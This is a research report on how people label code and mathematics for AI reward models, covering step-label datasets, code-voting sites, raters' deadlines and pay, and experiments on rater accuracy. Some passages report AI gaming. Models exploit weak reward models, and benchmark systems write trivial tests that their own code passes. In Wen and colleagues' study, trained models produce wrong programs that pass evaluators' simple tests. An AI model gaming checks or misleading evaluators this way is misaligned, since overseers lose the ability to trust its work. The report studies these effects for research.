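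The dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of raters' time, the researchers chose problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong. They had 20% of the solutions labelled twice, then removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others, along with problems that raters had reported as ambiguous. This removed about a fifth of the data. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a later collection with nearly the same rules, which also covered harder mathematics and commonsense questions.

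Raters with a reference solution still disagreed a good deal, even about school mathematics. When Uesato and colleagues evaluated their finished systems, two raters checked each of about 200 solutions per system, all with correct final answers. For the system that used the PRM to choose among its solutions, at least one rater found a mistake in 6.5% of the solutions, but both did in only 0.5%. For the system with the most flawed reasoning, the figures were 31.7% and 7.9%. Mistakes are hard to spot when the final answer is correct, and some of those that only one rater reported may have been false alarms.

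### OpenAI's PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection considerably harder than GSM8K. *ScalePRM* (2025) notes that the labels cover only 12,000 problems, about 67 labels per problem.

OpenAI gave every rater the same 30 questions at the start to screen for basic ability. In the second phase, it also mixed in solutions that its researchers had already labelled, and checked that raters agreed with those labels. Raters in the first phase often judged several possible next steps, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. In the second phase, they read complete solutions, stopped at the first mistake, and rated some alternatives to that step.

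The second-phase instructions offered three main ratings, which the dataset stores as 1, 0 and −1:

- **Great:** the step is correct, fits what came before, and is something a smart person might reasonably try. The rater should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify it, or longer if they are rusty on the subject.
- **Okay:** the step is correct and reasonable but adds nothing, for example because it repeats the problem.
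- **Bad:** the step is wrong, irrelevant, an obvious dead end, or too hard to verify.

Raters could use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem with a quick search. If they needed pencil and paper to follow a step, they were to mark it Bad (−1) because the model hadn't explained it well enough. This saved them from guessing, but it means a true statement that skips too much working gets the same label as a false one. A model trained on these labels learns what a person can easily check as well as what is correct.

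OpenAI told raters to pick whichever rating seemed justifiable if a step fell between two, and assured them they didn't have to be completely systematic. They could mark a step "Unsure" if the instructions didn't cover it, but were to do so sparingly. OpenAI planned to review those cases and update the instructions. Raters could also report a faulty problem, or give up on one that was taking too long.

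The released data include the correct answer and a worked solution for each problem, but this doesn't establish that raters saw either while they worked. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, state that their raters saw the reference solution.

PRM800K also records how long the rater spent on each solution. In one example from OpenAI, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. In its third step, the model's solution wrongly replaces 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The rater marked the first two steps Okay, caught the error in the third, and then rated four alternatives to that step. The seven ratings took 4 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 40 seconds each. OpenAI chose this example to explain the file format, so it may not be typical.

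### Labelling a solution of x² = 5x

The incomplete solution of x² = 5x from earlier in this report shows how the two sets of rules work. Suppose the model writes it in three steps:

| Step | Under the rules of Uesato and colleagues | Under OpenAI's second-phase rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We need all real x with x² = 5x. | Correct | Okay, because it only repeats the problem |
| 2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 5. | Incorrect, the first major mistake | Bad |
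| 3. Answer: x = 5. | Incorrect, because it follows the mistake | No label, because the rater has stopped |

The division is a major mistake because it discards the solution x = 0, and no later step can recover it without going back.

A small change in wording can move the mistake from step 2 to step 3. If step 2 reads "If x isn't 0, dividing both sides by x gives x = 5", it is true, and the model could still deal with x = 0 in the next line. OpenAI's instructions contain almost the same example, with the equation x² + x = 0. Raters should mark the conditional division as good, or perhaps only okay, and the final answer as bad because it leaves out a case. Under the rules of Uesato and colleagues, the first mistake would probably also be in step 3.

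Step labels also catch errors that checking only the final answer would miss. In the earlier simplification of 16/64, a rater reading line by line would reject the step that strikes out the sixes, even though the answer, 1/4, is right.

### Voting after the programs have run

BigCodeArena is a public website where people compare programs written by two anonymous models. A user types a request, both models write code, and the site runs both programs before showing either result. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people can't judge long programs reliably by reading them, because they would have to simulate the execution in their heads.

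The site supports ten languages and eight execution environments, for things such as web pages, games, diagrams and plain Python scripts. Users can click through a finished web page or play a game, and they can edit the code and rerun it. They then vote for one of the models, declare a tie, or mark both as bad. They can also rate correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design separately, so they can prefer one program's style while recording that the other is correct.

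Over five months, the researchers collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. The users were unpaid volunteers reached through open-source communities. Fifteen experts with varied programming experience also took part, following detailed guidelines. They were probably all co-authors, since the paper credits fifteen of its authors with annotation. After dropping conversations with fewer than two exchanges or no executed code, the researchers kept 4,731 votes.

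Running a program immediately exposes a crash, a blank page or a button that does nothing. In the researchers' main example, two models write code for a photo gallery, and both versions look reasonable as text. When the code runs, one version displays a working grid of sharp images and the other is clearly worse.

Errors that depend on the input, such as the earlier function's failure on negative numbers, are harder to expose. If a model's code only defines the function, running it displays nothing. If the code ends with a demonstration, the model has chosen the input, probably an ordinary list of positive numbers. A BigCodeArena user who suspects the bug can substitute negative numbers in a few seconds, which makes it much easier to confirm than in static text.

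Zhuo and colleagues also tested how well language models could predict the votes, with and without the programs' output. Output generally improved the predictions, but even the best model with output matched only 66.2% of the votes. For the seven proprietary models they tested, the average gain was 14.7 percentage points for diagrams, 9.2 for problem solving and 6.3 for games. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the gains as larger for games than for problem solving. Printed results evidently influenced votes on algorithms too. The experiment measured agreement with users who had seen the same output, so it doesn't show whether those users voted for the correct program.

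### Voting in the editor

Copilot Arena, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, collects votes from developers while they work (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). As the developer types, the extension displays two suggested continuations, one above the other in random order. The developer presses one key to accept the top one or another to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that generated it.

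In three months the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who received free access to the models instead of pay. Well under 1% of suggestions led to a vote, so the votes come from cases where a developer found at least one suggestion worth having.

These developers have some advantages over paid raters. They know what the code is for, can see the rest of the file, and will have to use the code they choose. But they vote before they can run a suggestion, because it isn't part of their file until they accept it, and a bug they find later doesn't change the vote. The median time from seeing the suggestions to voting was seven seconds, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both. Seven seconds may be enough for developers to recognise the line they were about to write, but a developer who had just typed the first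 line of a function for finding the largest number could easily accept a suggestion that starts from zero, which gives the wrong answer when every number is negative.

The ranking of models resembled those from other sites where people vote, with a correlation of 0.62 for the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a general website for comparing models. It had almost no correlation with three benchmarks that score models on set tasks (−0.15 to 0.10). Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback captures qualities that benchmarks miss, and they attribute much of the difference to their users' more varied work. Bugs that users missed could also contribute to the difference, since a vote counts whether or not the code works. The ranking covers only ten models, so these correlations are imprecise.

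### An hour for each task

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) employed three full-time professionals to annotate cases for *SWE-Cycle*, a benchmark for AI systems that fix problems in real software projects. The annotators had degrees in computing-related subjects and more than two years' experience of Python. For each case they had the problem description, the system's proposed changes, a reference patch (a set of changes known to fix the problem) and logs from running the code. They averaged about one task an hour, whereas a Copilot Arena user could cast some 500 votes in that time. At one task an hour, the 946 cases would have taken one person about 118 eight-hour days.

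The annotators checked SWE-Judge, an AI system that Guan and colleagues had built to score the submissions, rather than stating preferences between two programs. In 457 cases, they decided whether SWE-Judge or a conventional test script had reached the right verdict. In the other 489, they scored the work themselves on six scales from 0 to 2 and flagged any SWE-Judge scores that were too high, too low or based on something it had made up.

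In the 371 cases where SWE-Judge disagreed with the script, the annotators agreed with SWE-Judge 98.6% of the time. A second researcher who rechecked 48 cases without seeing the first verdicts found one discrepancy. The annotators had better evidence than any of the raters in the preference datasets, but they also had a verdict to confirm or reject. Confirming a plausible verdict is easier than finding a fault unprompted, so SWE-Judge's influence on the annotators may partly explain the high agreement.

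### The costs of references, tests and running code

A reference solution can bias a rater towards one way of solving a problem. In SWE-Cycle, the scoring guide for the full task lists close alignment with the reference patch among the qualities of the best code, so a different but equally good fix could lose a point. When Guan and colleagues withheld the reference patches from SWE-Judge, its average score from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points. They conclude that without a reference it overlooks faults. It may also have stopped marking down valid alternatives, and the rise doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment used an AI judge, so the size of the effect on human raters is unknown.

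In mathematics, raters are less likely to reject a valid alternative method when the reference is only a final answer, since every valid method should reach it. A full worked solution is more useful for locating a mistake, but a rater may distrust a proof that takes another route. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* reduces this risk somewhat by defining a mistake as a step that is incorrect or blocks the way to a correct solution, with no mention of matching the reference.

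Tests can be too strict or too lenient. Guan and colleagues used a language model to help sort 3,267 disagreements between SWE-Judge and the test scripts. In 36.0% of them the script was too strict, for example because it rejected code that did the same job in a different way. In 27.0% it was too lenient and passed a superficial fix. In another 32.8% the script itself broke down. The sorting relied on SWE-Judge's verdicts, though the annotators had confirmed nearly all of those they checked. A rater who trusted such a script would have repeated its mistakes, even on code they might have judged correctly by reading it.

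Reference answers and running code also restrict what a dataset can contain. GSM8K's answers are all whole numbers, which makes them easy to check but excludes proofs and explanations. BigCodeArena can run only code in its supported languages, and its researchers removed every conversation in which no code ran. That excludes requests to explain an error message, review a design or suggest a change to a fragment of a larger program. People ask AI models for all of these, and a rater has to judge the responses by reading them.

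Collecting this data is also expensive. Uesato and colleagues used only one collection of problems because recruiting raters who could evaluate the reasoning had a large upfront cost. Someone must also write each reference solution or maintain the environment in which the code runs.

### Why automatic checks have replaced many human comparisons

When a developer has a reference answer or a set of tests, software can often check answers without a rater. A script can compare a final answer with the reference, or run a program against its tests, in seconds and at almost no cost. It can also check every new answer a model writes during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check in place of a reward model and rewards the model when its answer passes.

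Another reason, besides cost, is that a language model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, such as scoring long or well-commented code too highly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes reward models as opaque and open to gaming, and credits RLVR with removing both problems where software can check the final result. This slightly overstates RLVR's benefits, because models can also exploit weak tests. Guan and colleagues report that the AI systems in their benchmark often wrote trivial tests that their own code was sure to pass.

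Uesato and colleagues had already found in 2022 that human labels added little to automatic ones on school mathematics. They trained their outcome reward model on 96 solutions per problem, or roughly 680,000 if they used the whole training set, all of which software could label. For the PRM, they started from this model and added 1,560 human-labelled solutions. When each model chose among candidate solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 4.4% and 3.5% respectively, a difference too small to mean much given how often the raters disagreed.

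Checking only the final answer missed some flawed reasoning. When a system started from a few examples and trained directly on whether its answers were right, 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. Training against the outcome reward model instead reduced this to 5.5%. The researchers were surprised that the reward model's predictions matched people's step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. They suggest that this may not hold for other kinds of problems.

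Researchers have since automated step labels as well. A common method is to take a partial solution, have a model complete it many times, and count how often the completions reach the known answer. If the success rate drops sharply after a step, that step was probably a mistake. *ScalePRM* notes that such methods still need a known answer. It proposes having a model check each step several times and combining the verdicts, which requires neither human labels nor known answers.

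Automatic step labels aren't always right. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) used the completion method to label the reasoning of models that write tests for faulty programs. The researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46, or about one in ten. That error rate may be acceptable for many purposes if the alternative is paying people to read hundreds of thousands of steps.

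*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids estimation by checking each step of a program against its type signature, which declares what kind of data an operation takes and returns. The check is quick and needs no labels. But both functions for finding the largest number take a list of numbers and return a number, so the broken one would pass a check based only on types.

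## What raters and the press report about time limits, skipping and pay

Running tests or working through a solution takes time, and developers' papers rarely state how much time raters had. Most public evidence about deadlines comes from raters, from documents that journalists obtained, and from lawsuits, and its quality varies. A leaked guideline is good evidence of what a company told raters to do, though not of what they did. Readers can check a named rater's account more easily than an anonymous one. A court complaint gives one side's allegations, and if the case settles, they remain untested. None of the sources here measured whether raters' labels were correct.

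The most detailed accounts come from contractors who rate answers for Google and from freelancers on Outlier, a platform that belongs to Scale AI.

### Google's rule on skipping unfamiliar subjects

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for workers at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters were previously told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form.

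The wording is fairly well established, since TechCrunch saw the guidance and Google's spokesperson discussed the change without disputing it. The spokesperson told Engadget that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood and could still give useful feedback on things like formatting.

That is reasonable if raters score formatting separately. But a rater who can't program, comparing the two functions for finding the largest number in a list, understands only the description and the comments, which only the broken function has. If the form asks which answer is better overall, a rater who likes the comments will vote for the broken function. Google could use the notes to exclude such votes, but Engadget doesn't report whether it does.

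The effect on label accuracy could be large. Suppose one rater in five can program and picks the correct function 90% of the time, while the others pick it 40% of the time because the wrong one looks better. If everyone who can't program skips the task, label accuracy is 90%. If nobody skips, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, no better than chance. One contractor objected to the new rule on similar grounds, saying they had thought skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified. NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3 was the opposite of Google's new one and required everyone outside the pool of software engineers to skip non-trivial code.

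Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. If Google uses them only for measurement, the rule is no evidence about the comparisons that trained Gemini's reward models. The word "directly" leaves some doubt about whether that is their only use, because ratings that train a reward model also affect the language model only indirectly. Even ratings used only for measurement could mislead Google about which of two models writes better code.

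Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which summarises a Wired report, says many of GlobalLogic's "super raters" had master's degrees or doctorates. But a degree helps only if the rater is given work in the right subject. One rater with a doctorate, whose employer isn't named, said they were recruited as a biology expert but did the same work as people without advanced degrees, apart from one task. This account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

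### Deadlines for Google's raters

Alba (2023) reported on the raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, in the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Six contract workers described growing workloads and more complex tasks. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and some workers earned as little as $14 an hour.

Raters also compared pairs of answers, for example about a Florida law, and judged them on helpfulness and relevance. Alba doesn't connect the three-minute deadline to these comparisons or to code. If the deadline did apply to code, raters would have hardly any time to check the answers, since reading a pair of average-length answers from Meta's coding comparisons for Llama 3 takes about three minutes.

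Raters checked answers lightly partly because of haste and partly because the guidelines allowed it. The guidelines told them to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search" and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines called the error minor in context. Light checking makes sense for a short biography but is a poor rule for code, where one wrong starting value can make a function useless for some inputs.

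Google replied that some workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed a claim by Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the contractor Appen, that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Stackhouse spoke under his own name and had warned Congress in a letter that the pace at which raters had to review answers could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The following month, six Appen raters lost their jobs and alleged that this was retaliation for organising. They were back at work within weeks, but the episode helps explain why most raters who talk to journalists ask for anonymity.

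Alba mentions programming only when describing workers at Accenture, who wrote answers for Bard and might compose a poem one day and debug code the next. They were supposed to submit as many answers as they could each day, so the pressure to work fast applied to writing answers rather than comparing them.

More recent evidence comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The interviewees described these limits, all anonymously:

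| Employer or platform | Task | Time limit | If the worker takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitive, a subcontractor of GlobalLogic | Fact-checking for Google | 5 minutes | Not stated, but managers watched times closely |
| Telus | Checking whether a YouTube video breaks the rules | 5 minutes, however long the video | Extra time unpaid, as the worker understood it |
| Outlier | Reading and grading an essay-length text, with feedback | About 5 minutes | Not stated |
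| Outlier | Not described | 1 hour | Task expires and the whole hour is unpaid |
| Outlier | Trying to make a model misbehave | 2 hours | No pay unless the attempt succeeds |

None of these workers described comparing programs or mathematical solutions. The five-minute limit at GlobalLogic is the closest example, because it applied to checking facts for Google.

In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because they lacked time, and 33% did so every week. When raters skip the tasks that take longest, they avoid some bad labels, but the dataset may end up with too few difficult problems.

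The percentages are only a rough guide to the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Employers' surveys can have the opposite bias. OpenAI's voluntary survey of InstructGPT's raters, for instance, found that nearly all respondents thought their pay was fair.

It's often unclear who sets the limits. Google said in 2023 that its suppliers determine pay, hours and assigned tasks. After layoffs in 2025, Sakshi Post quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. But a Digitive worker recalled that the person in charge of all rating projects for Google had told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet secured the project. If the worker's account is right, the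 pressure came from competition for Google's business, even if Google never specified a time.

### Timers and pay on Outlier and similar platforms

Outlier recruits people for their knowledge of particular subjects and pays them as independent contractors. The research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier or its competitors. Nearly all of them helped train language models, some by writing prompts and others by evaluating answers.

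According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an on-screen timer records Outlier workers' time. When the allotted time runs out, they can abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they receive nothing if they still haven't finished by the end of a further period. Two workers on different continents confirmed this, and an American teacher with a doctorate described losing two hours' pay. The system had flagged two problems in a document, and the teacher had fixed only one when the time expired.

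The Outlier workers interviewed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity described similar rules, as did a communications expert who worked through an unnamed broker and appears under a pseudonym in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. She said that the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task soon after she started, and that tasks that ran over went unpaid. The accounts come from separate investigations, so they are unlikely to describe a single badly managed project. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's allegations but didn't answer its specific questions.

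Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that Outlier had been an "incredibly helpful" source of income. Most of her work came in 30-minute blocks of reviewing anonymised conversations with products such as ChatGPT and rating the answers against a rubric. Most of her projects paid an average of $17 to $20 an hour.

Unpaid tests and training lower raters' real hourly pay. In the union's survey, 53% of respondents received no pay for the tests that qualified them for work, and 26% received none for training. A British doctoral student told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about 36 hours on paid work at Outlier and 12 on unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15, he averaged $11.25 an hour across paid and unpaid time, or less if he worked overtime at the lower rate. Raters who have already spent unpaid hours on a project have a strong reason to finish tasks on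 time and avoid suspension.

These accounts bear only indirectly on code and mathematics. The people quoted include language specialists, a journalist and a student of literature, but nobody identified as a programmer who compared programs. The platforms do recruit coders, and the time limits on coding projects might be generous or very tight.

Workers also rarely know which model or dataset they are contributing to. Outlier gives its clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch, makes workers sign confidentiality agreements, and forbids them from discussing who the client might be. Google's raters told Alba that they didn't know where the answers they judged came from or where their feedback went. Scale AI supplied raters for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3, but that doesn't mean Outlier's timers applied to either project.

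### Lawsuits over pay

The lawsuit most relevant to timers is *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a class action that a former worker filed in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint claimed that Scale AI attracted workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or deny payment when they exceeded a project's time limit. It also alleged that Scale AI wrongly treated them as independent contractors, who have no right under California law to the minimum wage or overtime pay.

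Scale AI disputed the claims and denies liability, but it has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the case. The court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Many of them labelled images or wrote answers and may never have compared two answers. Because the case ended without a trial, no court has ruled on whether the company cut pay in the way McKinney described.

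In May 2025, Clarkson Law Firm brought a similar class action on behalf of workers against Surge AI, the company behind the platform DataAnnotation, also alleging misclassification and failure to pay the minimum wage. No ruling or settlement in that case appears to be public. Gazetteer SF reported that in May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI.

### How payment changes the reward for checking

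These arrangements could affect labels on code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater comparing two programs needs 10 minutes to read both and choose one, or 30 minutes to write and run a few tests before choosing.

If the fee is fixed at $5 per comparison, the quick judgment earns the equivalent of $30 an hour and the careful one $10 an hour. In the 20 minutes spent on tests, the rater could have made two more quick judgments, so checking costs $10 in lost earnings. Other payment rules give different results:

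| Payment rule | Pay for 10 minutes | Pay for 30 minutes, with tests | Hourly equivalent of the careful judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10 |
| $30 an hour with no limit | $5.00 | $15.00 | $30 |
| $30 an hour for the first 15 minutes, then nothing | $5.00 | $7.50 | $15 |
| $30 an hour, but the task expires unpaid after 25 minutes | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |

The choice of rule changes pay only for the rater who tests the programs. Anthropic paid MTurk workers per task, as in the first row. The last row resembles the harshest rule that Outlier workers described, except that some projects reduced pay for a period before applying it.

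Even on an hourly wage, a rater who has to meet an average estimated time can't often spend half an hour on tests without risking their job.

A fixed fee may matter less when work is scarce. The $10 loss applies only if more comparisons are waiting, yet 66% of the respondents in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. When no other work is available, a rater on a fixed fee loses only time by running tests. But if the task expires after 25 minutes, a rater who spends 30 minutes checking loses the whole payment.

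Some raters will check anyway because they care about the work. For the rest, a platform could make checking worthwhile by reviewing some labels and penalising mistakes. Suppose it reviews 5% of comparisons and catches every wrong label among them, and that testing raises the rater's chance of being right from 50% to 95%. Testing then prevents a penalty in 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25% of comparisons. If testing loses the rater $10 in earnings per comparison, it is worthwhile only if each penalty costs more than $10 / 0.0225, or about $444, which is nearly 15 hours' pay at the quick rater's rate. A suspension could easily cost that much, and 31% of the survey's respondents had been suspended.

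The calculation assumes that reviewers catch the bug. A reviewer who is also in a hurry may prefer the commented function and mark down the rater who tested it. In a similar case, a former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had lowered the worker's marks, and that managers often discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks.

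## Experiments on how well raters judge correctness

Deadlines and pay help explain why a rater might not check an answer. To measure how many errors raters miss, researchers need answers whose correctness they already know. The experiments below date from 2022 to 2026, and most used models that newer ones surpassed long ago.

### Programmers choosing between two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, ran the experiment that most resembles an ordinary preference comparison. They showed software developers pairs of programs in which one was known to be more correct, faster or more secure. The 660 correctness pairs came from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection. Each pair set a human-written solution against a model's program that had failed at least one test. The tests came from the enlarged sets that Liu, Xia and colleagues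 published in 2023, so even programs with subtle bugs counted as wrong.

Eighteen developers judged the pairs, three to each pair. Two thirds had computer science degrees, nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced. They took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, excluding the longest 1% of times. Judging correctness took 6.8 minutes, and judging efficiency or security took about 9.

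The majority of three scored 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. These scores include half a point for every pair on which the group had no clear preference. Liu and colleagues publish the size of that uncertain share, which makes it possible to separate undecided pairs from wrong ones:

| Criterion | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Score | "Very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
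| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 31.8% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% | 11.3% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% | 19.2% |

The group rarely chose the broken program outright. When it preferred one program on correctness, it was right 93% of the time. OpenAI dropped ties from InstructGPT's training data, and applying that rule here would have left labels that were about 93% accurate. NVIDIA's raters couldn't declare a tie. If that rule had forced the undecided programmers to guess, accuracy would have been back at about 85%.

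A single programmer would probably have done worse than the majority. If we ignore ties and assume the three made mistakes independently, a majority score of 85% implies that each was right about 75% of the time. The 75% figure is more relevant to datasets with one label per comparison, such as most of InstructGPT's.

The programmers' confidence didn't match their accuracy. Every programmer reported high or very high confidence in all three categories. They were more often very confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security. In most security pairs, they were evidently confident that the two programs were equally safe, even though an automatic analyser had found a vulnerability in only one. The published figures don't link confidence to individual judgments, so it's unclear whether the most confident judgments were more often right.

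Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the programmers ran the code, or whether any who did were more accurate. They describe no execution environment, but they report from the programmers' notes that confidence was higher for correctness partly because people can assess it by "manual testing". This suggests that at least some ran the programs on their own computers.

The programmers missed some obvious errors. One task required, in certain cases, a count of the lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three programmers overlooked the word "lower-case". The project page for *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* suggests that they liked the wrong program for its simplicity. Running the code wouldn't have helped someone who had misread the task, because the output would have matched what they expected. In another pair, one program failed when the input was zero,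 but the programmers couldn't decide between the two.

The experiment probably made correctness easier to judge than it is in most preference data. The programs were short, self-contained functions, and the researchers removed comments by default because comments don't affect whether code works. When they put the comments back, two of their own preference models became less accurate on correctness, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. They didn't repeat this test with people, so it's unclear whether comments would distract them as much.

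### Wrong programs that pass a rater's tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge single answers as right or wrong, and compared answers from a model before and after further training. One task used programming problems from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The other used questions about long stories and articles, each with two possible answers and an argument from the model for one of them.

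Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. All were experienced in Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. They had 10 minutes per program and could write test cases and run the code. For the reading task, the raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 16 minutes of reading, so these raters only had time to search for relevant parts.

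The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they misjudged answers overall. The first measure includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built on people's judgments of this kind of question, and another with a reward model built on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

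| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All verdicts mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The students correctly judged only 54% of the programs produced after training, barely better than chance, and nine of the ten made more mistakes than before. They had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

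Most of the explanation is how the students tested code. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that handled simple inputs and failed on harder ones. In the main experiment, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student had written, while its wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test. Running the code exposed the error only if the rater thought of the right input, as with the function that starts its search from zero.

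The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled conditions, so the students had to rely more on their tests. In one example, the later program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but only the later one passed every test the student tried.

The payment scheme may have made the students' verdicts less cautious. Students earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for admitting complete uncertainty. A student who guessed at random with full confidence would therefore have earned $5 on average. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

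#### Criticism of the training setup

A later critique questions whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that training had cut the reading passages so short that, according to an assessment by GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained this way has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as part of a realistic design, though their paper doesn't mention them.

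Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training hadn't improved it. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy barely improved, but they still didn't see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the language model may also have mattered.

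The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The process cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics didn't rerun this part or repeat any of the human judgments.

Their findings weaken the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but the result about the students' judgment still stands. The students accepted nearly half of the programs that had failed testing, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code.

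### Contractors who spent 50 minutes on a program

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested people from the pool of contractors who labelled ChatGPT's training data. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. Others wrote critiques of the altered programs without knowing what was wrong. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. The median time per critique was about 50 minutes, more than six times the average in the code preference experiment.

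The contractors still caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than two AI critics did. One critic was ChatGPT with a suitable prompt, and the other was CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained to find faults. After reading the contractors' critiques, the researchers attributed the difference mainly to the critiques being short. They also thought that some contractors lacked knowledge the task required, for example of a particular Python library, and that some bugs were very hard to find.

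The bugs were deliberately harder than usual. OpenAI asked the contractors who inserted them to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques of programs with natural errors, which were easier for people to spot and, on average, less serious. Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases, compared with more than 80% for inserted bugs. The researchers believe that some people could outperform the models, but they describe their reviewers as representative of the experienced contractors used for ChatGPT.

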